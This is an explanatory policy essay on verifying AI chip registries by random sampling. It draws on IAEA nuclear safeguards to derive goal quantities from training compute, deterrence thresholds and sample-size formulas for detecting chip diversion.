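# Auditing a registry of AI chips by random sampling: sample sizes, detection thresholds and the diversion that could stay hidden

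## What a chip registry records and what a sample of it can test

An AI chip registry lists individual AI chips, each with a unique identifier, its owner and the location the owner has declared. An audit by random sampling tests the registry without a full count. Inspectors pick entries at random, look for those chips in person, and infer from the result how many of the others could be missing. Accountants check stockrooms in much the same way, as do inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. For AI chips, the method is still a proposal. Its advocates want it mainly to enforce US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and some also see a use for it in a future international agreement on AI.

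### Chips, servers and registry entries

The chips in question are AI accelerators, processors that do very many simple calculations at once, which is most of the work in training and running a large AI model. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from 2022, is the usual reference model. Several accelerators share a server, a stack of servers fills a rack, and a data centre connects rows of racks on a fast network so that thousands of chips can work on one model. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, mention a Supermicro server that holds eight H100s. The easiest label to read is on the outside of the server, but an inspector who reads only that label has counted eight chips without seeing any of them.

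There is no standard format for a registry entry, but the proposals agree on its core contents. In *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*, Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023) propose that sellers register each sale with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, using the unique ID the chip received at manufacture. Sellers would also have to report second-hand sales and lost or destroyed chips to BIS. A workable entry would therefore hold the identifier, the model, the current owner, the declared site (ideally down to the rack and server), the date of the last change, and whether the chip is still active. When a chip fails or is returned to its maker, lost or shredded, the owner reports a write-off and the entry leaves the active registry.

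Keeping these entries current is probably harder than creating them. Some buyers get chips directly from Nvidia, others from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others from resellers who bought from a distributor. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, count only a few major distributors but describe the resellers who buy from them as a diffuse global network of small firms. Avellar and Grunewald want a registry to cover re-exports from third countries as well as exports from the United States, but concede that some of the governments and firms involved may not cooperate.

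Diversion means moving a registered chip to an undeclared place or user while the registry still shows it as accounted for. An operator who rents computing power over the internet to a forbidden customer but leaves every chip in its rack has not diverted any chips under this definition, and an inspector looking for hardware would find all of it. Schneider and colleagues, however, see little practical difference between using an exported chip and using one through the cloud.

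Chips differ in power, so a bare count can mislead. Analysts often convert counts to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. US export rules measure capacity in total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A new US rule uses a threshold of 12 million TPP, which TechCrunch put at about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By that estimate, one H100 has about 16,000 TPP, and a chip rated at 32,000 TPP would count as two H100-equivalents. The conversion is crude because it ignores memory and networking, which also affect what a cluster can do.

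### Why a few checks can expose a large diversion

Suppose that a registry lists 100 chips, that the owner has secretly sold 10 of them, and that an inspector checks 5 entries drawn at random. The first chip drawn is present with a chance of 90 in 100. If it is, 99 entries remain, of which 89 are sound, so the second is present with a chance of 89 in 99, and so on down to the fifth. The chance that all five are where they should be is

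(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) × (86/96) ≈ 0.58.

An inspector who checks a twentieth of the stock has about a 42% chance of finding at least one missing chip. With 20 checks, the chance rises to about 90%. Certainty takes 91 checks, because the first 90 could all fall on chips that are there. The 71 checks after the 20th therefore add only about 10 percentage points.

Smaller thefts are harder to detect. If a single chip is missing, 5 checks will find the gap only 5% of the time. A clean result shows only that a diversion of ten chips would have had a 42% chance of being detected, which does not prove that all 100 are in place. Whether that is good enough depends on how many missing chips the inspectorate can tolerate.

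These calculations assume that the owner cannot predict the draw or bring back missing chips after it. An owner who learns a week ahead which five chips will be drawn needs to recover only the missing chips among those five. A draw of five includes, on average, 0.5 of the ten missing chips, so most of the time he needs to bring back one chip or none. The calculations also assume that the inspector can tell a chip is missing even when a dummy with the right sticker sits in its slot.

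### Three questions about a site

An inspector might want to know whether the registered chips are present, whether the chips on the floor are registered, and whether some chips never entered the registry. These questions need different evidence, and a sample drawn from the registry can test only the first. A chip without an entry cannot be selected, however large the sample is. A hall with 10,000 registered chips and 2,000 unregistered ones would pass even if the inspector checked every entry.

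To find those 2,000, the inspector has to start from the racks instead of the registry, picking positions at random, reading the identifiers of the chips there and looking them up. This takes little extra work once the inspector is in the building, but it can't find chips in a warehouse that nobody has declared.

Evidence of chips that never entered the registry has to come from outside it, mainly from records of what factories made and sellers shipped. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Registering chips at the factory would therefore involve few companies. Chips are harder to track further down the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald propose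 tracing a random sample of chips through contracts, bills of lading and warehouse records, but only for direct sales by US companies and their subsidiaries. They think following every chip through resellers is not feasible, and smugglers can forge documents.

The IAEA's early safeguards relied heavily on inspections of facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald say contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's clandestine nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency now considers everything it can learn about a state's nuclear capabilities. A chip inspectorate that relied on sampling its registry could similarly miss undeclared chips, even if its sampling statistics were excellent.

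### Counting items and measuring bulk material

Most of the statistics come from nuclear safeguards, which deal with two kinds of stock, items and bulk material. A fuel assembly, a bundle of sealed rods with a serial number, is an item. Inspectors count the assemblies, read the numbers and check that nobody has tampered with the rods. Uranium powder and plutonium solution are bulk material, with no pieces to count. The operator has to weigh the powder or measure the volume of the liquid, then send a small sample to a laboratory, and each step introduces some error. The records and the measurements therefore rarely agree exactly, even when nothing has been diverted. The difference is called the material unaccounted for (MUF), and the hard question at a bulk plant is whether it is too large to be measurement error.

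Chips are counted in whole numbers, and chips unaccounted for is the difference between the number the records list as present and the number found in a count. Even an honest operator may have some chips unaccounted for, because a clerk mistypes an identifier, a technician replaces a failed chip and forgets to log it, or a server moves to another hall. But each of these discrepancies involves a particular chip, so someone with enough patience can trace it, unlike a missing gram that results from a scale's measurement error.

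This makes chips easier to account for than plutonium, though I think the comparison with fuel assemblies has limits. An assembly is metres long and dangerously radioactive after use, while Schneider and colleagues note that an AI chip usually fits in a shoebox.

 Avellar and Grunewald add that a cheater may be able to forge the serial numbers on chips and racks.

### An invented registry for the worked examples

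The later calculations use an invented registry of 10 million chips, with 10,000 at each of 1,000 sites. The goal quantity, the smallest diversion the audit is designed to catch, is 10,000 chips. These round numbers do not estimate any real stock. For simplicity, every chip counts as one H100-equivalent and sits in a server with eight chips.

In this illustrative calculation, each site has 1,250 servers and the goal quantity is one chip in every thousand. A cheater could reach it by emptying a single site or by taking 10 chips, little more than one server's worth, from each of the 1,000 sites. A random sample from the whole list is equally likely to catch either scheme, since 10,000 of the 10 million entries are false in both, but the schemes are very different for inspectors who have to travel to the chips. In the same calculation, five checks would have about a 0.5% chance of finding a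 missing chip, compared with 42% in the small example.

### Where the proposal came from

Schneider and colleagues made an early public case for sampling in July 2023, in an article first published in *Foreign Policy*. BIS had long made end-use checks on large devices such as lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, but sellers ship controlled chips by the million and officials could not track each one. Schneider and colleagues argued that BIS could ignore the occasional stolen chip and look for smuggling on the scale of a supercomputer, because the most worrying uses need thousands of chips running for weeks. They thought 5,000 random inspections a year would detect smuggling on that scale with more than 90% confidence.

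Three months later Grunewald and Aird recommended a BIS registry of controlled chips outside the United States, partly because it would allow random inspections or having owners mail in selected chips. Belfield proposed an international version, a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would introduce unique IDs and a registry in its first phase and random audits in its second. Yonadav Shavit in 2023, and later Mauricio Baker and colleagues, gave formulas for how many chips to sample.

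### The law in December 2026

No universal registry of AI chips appears to exist. In September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald still described a central registry as something BIS "could establish". BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these show cumulative shipments, not what is on a site today. Its general record-keeping rule does not require inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald name one exception, the Data Center Validated End-User authorization, which let approved data centres receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each export. Its holders had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

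That exception seems to be gone. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the government never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) both list the Data Center Validated End-User authorization among the provisions that the new rule removes. The official summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mentions the rescission but does not name the programme. However, the programme is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, which split it into a "universal" and a "national" version, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The two law firms' wording suggests that the new rule removes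 the whole programme, but confirming that this includes the original authorization would require checking the amended regulations.

The November rule creates some new reporting. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if BIS receives certain reports. Katten describes monthly reports by the recipients, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips must report. The difference matters to an auditor because the recipient knows what chips it still has, while the exporter may know only what it shipped. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, which may bring the country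 closer to an inventory.

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to carry or be covered by a mechanism for detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Unnamed sources told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed in early December to include it in the final text. The Act is not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

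Even then, the Act would not amount to a sampling programme. The committee's version, as quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of about four mechanisms the Commerce Department may choose from. Another is checking location by signal delay. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an owner who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive. The objection is valid for any audit of this kind, but the quoted clause would not stop the department from choosing random dates and random chips. The committee's text gives the department a year from enactment to impose the requirement, so for a bill signed this December the deadline would be the end of 2027.

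## Choosing how large a diversion must be caught, how soon and with what certainty

An inspectorate cannot work out how many chips to check until someone has decided how large a diversion the checks must catch, how quickly and with what certainty. In the invented registry, the goal quantity of 10,000 chips is only a round number. Nuclear inspectors in the early 1970s similarly had a duty to detect diversion but no figures for how much they had to detect, how soon or how surely.

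### How the IAEA got its numbers

States that join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without having nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections. The agency's 1972 model agreement for these states gives the objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and adds that the risk of early detection should deter diversion. It doesn't define "timely" or "significant". According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA left that to a panel of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation. In 1977, after several years of work, the group gave the agency estimates for the significant quantity, detection time, detection probability and false-alarm probability. It called them provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not requirements, and the agency accepted them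 on that basis.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich the material further. These amounts allow for losses in processing and machining, so they are not the same as critical masses, the minimum needed for a chain reaction.

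The detection time depends on the conversion time, which is the IAEA's term for how long a state would need to turn stolen material into bomb components. The agency assumes that the state has already built its workshops, rehearsed the process with substitute materials and finished the non-nuclear parts. Its estimates of conversion time leave out transport and final assembly. The table lists them beside the detection goals that Cochran quoted from an earlier edition of the glossary.

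| Material diverted | Time to make bomb components | Detection goal in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Detection probability combines the chance of selecting at least one defective item with the chance of recognising the defect. IAEA planners set separate targets for each state, and the glossary gives the example of a 50% chance of detecting fresh fuel items from which most or all of the material is missing. The agency suggests a small false-alarm probability, such as 1%, because staff have to investigate every alarm.

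### The dispute over the nuclear numbers

Cochran thought the significant quantities were about eight times too large for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. He relied on estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, of how much material a bomb needs. By those estimates, a bomb with the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT would take about 1 kg of plutonium if its makers had high technical skill. A 20,000-tonne bomb made with low skill would take 6 kg, which is not far below the IAEA's 8 kg once processing losses are included. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what level of skill and size of bomb inspectors should plan for.

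His objection to the times seems stronger. Cochran accepted the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal, noting that Los Alamos probably made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A goal of one month would therefore let the state finish its components before anyone notices. Even ten days would be too short for diplomacy, because IAEA staff have to write a report and the agency's board has to consider it before going to the UN Security Council. Cochran concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to hold a significant quantity of such material. He added that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

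The IAEA's 2022 values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are the same ones Cochran criticised in 2005. Its allowance for processing losses partly addresses his criticism but cannot explain a factor of eight. The agency has become more flexible about time, and now plans around the steps a particular state would need to take to get a bomb. The think tank FDD (2017) reported that internal guidelines still set minimum goals for quantity and timeliness, but that the agency's implementation report no longer showed whether inspectors had met them.

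A smaller significant quantity would have meant more checks at declared facilities, but it would probably have done little about undeclared ones such as Iraq's. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, traces the most notable failures to undeclared facilities.

### From a training run to a number of chips

For AI chips, the closest equivalent of a bomb's worth of plutonium is the number of chips needed to train a model that the inspectorate wants to prevent. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that the chips carry out. The conversion is

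chips = training FLOP / (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds).

Utilisation is how fast the chips run in practice, as a share of their top speed. It is always below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Ninety days contain 7.776 million seconds, so at 40% utilisation one chip does

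10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 3,200 H100-equivalents, and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP about 161,000. For comparison, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

The number of chips a cheater needs depends heavily on the assumed length of the run and the utilisation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses the same formula but assumes a full year and perfect utilisation. A run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP then needs 314 H100s, about a tenth of the 3,200 above. The longer run accounts for a factor of four and the higher utilisation for a factor of two and a half. No real cluster runs at full speed for a year, but for an inspectorate this assumption errs on the safe side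 because it leads to a smaller goal quantity and a stricter audit.

An inspectorate has to choose the goal quantity and the detection time together, because time has such a large effect on how many chips a run needs. The next table shows how many H100-equivalents would complete a run in 30, 90 or 365 days at 40% utilisation.

| Size of training run | 30 days | 90 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
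| 10^24 FLOP | 960 | 320 | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9,600 | 3,200 | 790 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 96,000 | 32,000 | 7,900 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 482,000 | 161,000 | 39,600 |

A cheater would need 790 chips to complete a 10^25 run if the diversion went unnoticed for a year, but 9,600 if inspectors could find it and have it stopped within a month. Slow audits therefore have to look for smaller diversions. In the invented registry, 10,000 missing chips could finish a 10^25 run in 29 days and a 10^26 run in about 290 days, but would need four years for 5 × 10^26 (illustrative arithmetic). An annual audit with a goal quantity of 10,000 chips might be reasonable against the 5 × 10^26 run, but would usually discover the 10^25 run long after it had finished.

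Cochran's point about diplomacy applies here too. Suppose a run takes 90 days, inspectors need 30 days to confirm that chips are missing, and a government needs another 30 to find them and switch them off. That leaves 30 days for the audit to detect the loss. The time needed to move and install the chips would add to this, but a cautious planner would follow the IAEA and assume that the cheater has a powered building ready.

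Shavit calculates that training slowly on fewer chips would raise a cheater's chance of escape by less than 5%, because each chip would go through more rounds of sampling before the run finished. The advantage is small only if inspectors keep sampling throughout the run.

### The thresholds that researchers have published

Published figures range from about a dozen chips to hundreds of thousands, mainly because researchers want to prevent different things. Shavit wants governments to be able to enforce rules on large training runs without affecting personal computers, and he calculates the chips needed for runs of several sizes rather than picking one number. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would need 10 H100s for a year. One the size of Google's PaLM, from 2022, would need 82. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training)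 would need about 4,000, and one with ten trillion would need 412,000.

The supercomputer-scale smuggling that Schneider and colleagues want to catch points to a goal of thousands of chips.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set a far lower limit. They want an international agreement to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. Chips that shared a site, had a fast connection or worked together would have to be in a declared, monitored facility if their combined computing capacity or memory exceeded that of 16 H100s. Two servers with eight H100s each would be just within the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it.

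Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s partly because of how long a cheater would have to wait. Assuming 50% utilisation and faster, 8-bit arithmetic, they calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. With the 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation used above, reaching 10^24 would take almost five years. They also chose 16 because that many H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists were unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. They doubted that anyone could enforce a much lower limit, although they say it might have to fall to eight. They expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

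However, the 16-chip limit, which determines the clusters owners must declare, would make a poor goal quantity for random sampling. For a 90% chance of detecting that 16 chips were missing from the invented registry, inspectors would have to check about 1.3 million of its 10 million entries (illustrative arithmetic). Scher and colleagues rely on sales records, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites to find small clusters. An inspectorate could adopt their limit for declarations and still choose a goal quantity of thousands of chips for its sample.

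The supply of chips outside the registry limits how small a diversion is worth catching. Shavit notes that manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. If a cheater can buy 5,000 untracked chips, an expensive audit to catch a diversion of 500 registered ones gives little protection.

The goal should also be a number of chips, not a percentage of the registry. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their number and not only on their share of the world's stock. Ten thousand chips can train the same model whether the registry lists 1 million or 100 million. A goal of 0.1% would let the tolerated diversion grow as the industry grew.

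### Where the comparison with plutonium fails

The IAEA's way of planning carries over well enough to chips. An inspectorate can ask what harm it wants to prevent, how much material the harm requires and how long it would take. The answers for chips will need revising more often than those for plutonium, because they depend on an industry that changes every year. The plutonium answers depend mostly on physics, so figures from 1977 could stay in use for decades.

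Chips can be reused after a training run, unlike the plutonium in a bomb. The 3,200 chips that complete a 10^25 run in 90 days could, in two years, complete eight such runs or a single run eight times as large. Early diversions are therefore worse than late ones, and recovering the chips still has some value after a run has finished, although it would not recover the model. Shavit points out that people can copy a trained model undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

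Newer chips do more work, so a diverter needs fewer of them. Shavit expected chips three times as fast as the H100 within several years, and about 1,070 of those could do the work of 3,200 H100s. Stating the goal in H100-equivalents solves most of this problem, as long as inspectors convert it into a count for each chip model before drawing the sample.

Better algorithms are harder to allow for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a goal of 10,000 chips would have to fall to about 3,300 after one year, 370 after three and 14 after six, which is too few to fill two servers (illustrative arithmetic). Cochran and the IAEA disagreed by a factor of eight, and on this trend better algorithms would require a reduction that large in less than two years. Progress can also come in jumps.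 In the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold saving by itself.

Whether the goal has to fall this fast depends on the harm. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as designing a weapon, each improvement in algorithms puts it within reach of a smaller cluster. If the danger is that a rival catches up with the best models, the size of the largest training runs matters instead, and that has been growing. Shavit thinks the runs of greatest concern may be those near the frontier, which would remain detectable with few samples. An export-control agency could reasonably take his view, but it would not suit the agreement that Scher and colleagues want, because they fear absolute capability. Their draft would restrict research on algorithms partly to keep its thresholds from becoming obsolete.

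The training formula also leaves out other uses of chips. Companies and armies need chips to run finished models for users, which engineers call inference, and researchers need them for experiments that never become large training runs. Neither use has an obvious minimum like the amount of material needed for a bomb. A hundred chips can serve some users, and a thousand can serve roughly ten times as many. Scher and colleagues concede that their framework concentrates on training, and that controlling inference would take more invasive measures. If the purpose is to deny a country computing power in general, every diverted chip does some damage. The goal quantity then depends on how much damage the inspectorate will tolerate, which the formula cannot determine.

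Small diversions can also add up. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a significant quantity disappears at once, from protracted diversion, in which it leaves in small amounts over an accounting period. A chip registry can help expose protracted diversion because false entries accumulate if the owner leaves them in place. An owner who diverts 6,000 chips a year stays below a goal of 10,000 in the first year, but by the second year inspectors could find any of 12,000 false entries. He can avoid this by reporting the chips he has already diverted as write-offs. The goal quantity should therefore cover all diversions over several years, including those hidden as write-offs. It should also cover several owners together, since ten smugglers with 1,000 chips each could supply the same buyer.

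### Keeping the goal up to date

The simplest arrangement is to fix a number of H100-equivalents and review it on a set date. Owners and inspectors would know what standard applied, but the IAEA's experience suggests that a provisional number can last a very long time. A chip goal that nobody revised would soon be too lax. As an illustration, suppose that inspectors check enough chips for a 90% chance of detecting 10,000 missing ones, and never check more. If the dangerous quantity fell by two-thirds each year, their chance of detecting a dangerous diversion would drop to about 54% after one year and 23% after two.

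The inspectorate could avoid that with an automatic formula that keeps the training threshold fixed and divides the goal each year by the estimated improvement in algorithms. The number of checks, and much of the cost, would rise at about the same rate, so cutting the goal to a third would mean inspecting roughly three times as many chips. But the estimate would be easy to dispute, and because it is an average, a single discovery could outpace it.

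Evidence from actual models would be a better guide than a trend. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an international technical body would monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and arrange tests of the resulting models, partly to learn whether its thresholds were still safe. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could do what once took 10^25, the inspectorate could put the smaller figure into the chip formula, though this only works for training that the body can observe.

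Someone must also have the authority to act on the evidence. Baker suggests updating a compute threshold so that it continues to cover high-risk development as algorithms improve. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre would let an international agency lower its limit on computation for the same reason. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. A government that had just found a way to train with fewer chips might have a strong reason to do so.

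A formula that lowers the goal each year, with an emergency power to lower it further, seems most workable. The goal would then fall even if the council could not agree, and a government that wanted a laxer audit would have to argue for it openly.

### How much certainty deters a cheater

That leaves the detection probability. Inspectors often aim for 90% or 95% by convention, but if the purpose is deterrence, the right level depends on what a cheater stands to gain and lose. Let G be the gain from a diversion that stays hidden, L the loss if inspectors catch it, and p the chance that they do. On average the cheater can expect

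(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Cheating doesn't pay when this is below zero, which happens when

p > G / (G + L).

Suppose a reseller is considering diverting 10,000 chips, which would cost about $310 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. He would make a profit of $150 million on the black market, but being caught would cost him $350 million in fines, confiscated goods and lost business. The detection probability needed to deter him is then 150 / (150 + 350), or 30%, so an audit with a 90% chance of catching him should be more than enough. If he stood to lose only $50 million, the threshold would rise to 75%. Raising the fine could therefore be much cheaper than inspecting more chips.

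The p in this condition is the chance that the diversion is both detected and punished. If an audit had a 90% chance of detecting it but only one detection in three led to a penalty, p would be 30% and the reseller would just break even. Slow detection also weakens deterrence. If the inspectors arrive after he has spent or hidden his profit, he keeps G even if he is punished, and the condition becomes p > G/L, which requires a p above 43% for the same reseller. If G were larger than L, even certain punishment would not deter him.

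States present a harder problem. Nobody can reliably estimate the value of a secret AI model that might give a government a military advantage, and officials in the same government may disagree about it. L depends on how other countries react, which they may not know themselves in advance. They might impose sanctions or keep quiet to protect a trade deal. The government will also act on its own estimate of p, which could be far from the inspectorate's. Shavit makes the simplifying assumption that a cheater breaks the rules only if he can still appear to comply. That may describe a company with a valuable reputation, but a government that is ready to leave the agreement has much less to lose from exposure.

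The gain from cheating (G) and the probability of detection (p) also affect each other. Baker argues that weak verification makes countries less afraid of being caught and also gives each one a reason to cheat first in case the others do. The gain from cheating would then be largest where detection was least likely. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and claims only that better detection should increase it.

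An inspectorate can still use the condition to work out whom an audit would deter. For a given p, the audit deters anyone whose gain is less than p/(1 − p) times the loss. That multiple is 1 when p is 50%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Moving from 90% to 95% takes only about 30% more checks, so it may be worthwhile when the possible cheater is a state.

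## Calculating how many chips to check

Once an inspectorate has chosen a goal quantity and a detection probability, the only other number it needs to calculate its sample size is N, the number of chips in the registry. M is the number of chips missing, and n is the number checked. The calculation assumes that inspectors pick chips at random from the whole registry, never pick the same chip twice in one sample, and always notice when a chip is missing.

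### The exact chance and the IAEA's shortcut

In the example of 100 chips with 10 missing, the chance of drawing five sound chips in a row was a product of five fractions. With letters in place of the numbers, the chance that the audit misses the diversion is

If M of the N chips in a registry have been diverted and an inspector picks n different chips at random, the probability that the sample includes none of the diverted chips is (N − M)/N × (N − M − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − M − n + 1)/(N − n + 1).

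The chance of a miss comes from the hypergeometric distribution. It equals the number of ways to pick n chips from the N − M sound ones, divided by the number of ways to pick n chips from all N. The detection probability is one minus this chance. No simple rearrangement gives n, so a computer has to try one sample size after another until the chance of a miss is low enough.

The IAEA uses a shortcut. If inspectors check n of N entries, any particular missing chip escapes the draw with a chance of 1 − n/N. Suppose that each of the M missing chips escapes independently of the others. All of them then escape with a chance of (1 − n/N)^M. Setting this equal to b, the accepted chance of missing the diversion, gives

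n = N × (1 − b^(1/M)),

rounded up to a whole number. For a 90% detection probability, b is 0.1. With 100 chips and 10 missing, the shortcut gives 20.6, or 21 checks, while the exact calculation gives 20.

The shortcut gives a slightly larger sample than necessary because it treats each missing chip's chance of going unchecked as independent of the others. Only N − n entries on the list go unchecked, and each missing chip among them leaves one fewer for the rest. The true chance that the sample includes none of the missing chips is therefore a little below b.

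Krieger and Burr (2016), in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, proved that the shortcut never adds more than three unnecessary checks if b is at least 5%, whatever the size of the stock. Before rounding, the excess is always less than the natural logarithm of 1/b, which is just under 3 when b is 5%. Three extra checks matter only when the sample is tiny. If 95 of 100 items are false, one check has a 95% chance of finding a false item, so one is enough when b is 5%, but the shortcut gives four. With 150 false items among 377, it gives eight when six are enough. A chip inspectorate making thousands of checks can ignore the difference.

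In nuclear work M is usually a weight, which inspectors divide by the content of one item. A 1982 IAEA manual gives the example of a fuel plant with 12,000 items of feed material, each containing 20 kg of uranium. Inspectors wanted a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg. An operator would have to empty 75 items to take that much, so inspectors needed to check 470.

Nuclear inspectors must also allow for an operator who takes a little from many items instead of emptying a few. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) gives a made-up but realistic example of 500 cylinders, each with 60 kg of uranium-235. An operator who wants 75 kg could take most of the material from two cylinders, or 150 grams from each of the 500. Inspectors are unlikely to pick either of the two cylinders, but would easily notice the loss if they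 did. If all 500 were 150 grams short, any cylinder they picked would be short, but they might not be able to measure the difference. The IAEA therefore calculates the detection probability for many schemes between these extremes and reports the lowest.

No one can divert a fraction of a working chip, so a chip inspectorate can skip that search, but it still has to allow for chips of unequal power. Krieger and Burr's proof applies to items with equal contents, and they expect a varied stock to need a larger sample. If the inspectorate wants to detect a diversion of 10,000 H100-equivalents and some registered chips count as two each, a cheater needs to take only 5,000 of those, so the inspectorate needs about twice as many checks to catch him. It can plan for the most powerful model in the registry or sample each model separately.

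### Why the ratio N/M governs the sample

The next table applies the IAEA formula to the invented registry of 10 million chips (illustrative arithmetic, rounded).

| Chips missing | Share of registry | Checks for 50% | Checks for 90% | Checks for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 690 | 2,300 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 6,900 | 23,000 | 29,900 |
| 100 | 0.001% | 69,000 | 228,000 | 295,000 |
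| 16 | 0.00016% | 424,000 | 1.34 million | 1.71 million |

Each tenfold cut in the number missing raises the number of checks about tenfold. As long as the sample is a small part of the registry, the formula is very close to

n ≈ ln(1/b) × N/M,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 90% detection probability, ln(1/b) is about 2.3. If one chip in a thousand is missing, 1,000 checks will turn up one missing chip on average, but about 37% of such samples will contain none. Making 2.3 times as many checks brings that chance down to 10%.

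The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the registry if the share of missing chips stays the same. Inspectors need 2,303 checks to detect that 10,000 chips are missing from 10 million, and 2,277 to detect that 100 are missing from 100,000. Even at a single site with 10,000 chips, they would need 2,057 checks to detect that 10 are missing. Applying this standard to each of the 1,000 sites, rather than to the registry as a whole, would therefore raise the total from 2,303 checks to about 2 million.

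If the goal is to detect the loss of a fixed number of chips, as the previous section recommended, the sample has to grow with the registry. Detecting the loss of 10,000 chips from a registry of 100 million would take about 23,000 checks, ten times as many as for a registry of 10 million.

The simple ratio overstates the number of checks needed when the sample is a large part of the stock. For 16 missing chips it gives 1.44 million checks, about 7% too many, because inspectors never check the same chip twice and the pool of unchecked chips shrinks as they go. This reduction doesn't help much in practice. If only one chip were missing, inspectors would still have to check 9 million of the 10 million to have a 90% chance of finding it.

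The formula also lets us test the claim by Schneider and colleagues that 5,000 random inspections a year would detect large-scale smuggling with more than 90% confidence. If each inspection covers one chip, 5,000 inspections have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip when about 4,600 are missing from a registry of 10 million, or 460 from a registry of 1 million. The claim therefore seems reasonable for a smuggled supercomputer with thousands of chips, if the registry isn't much larger than 10 million.

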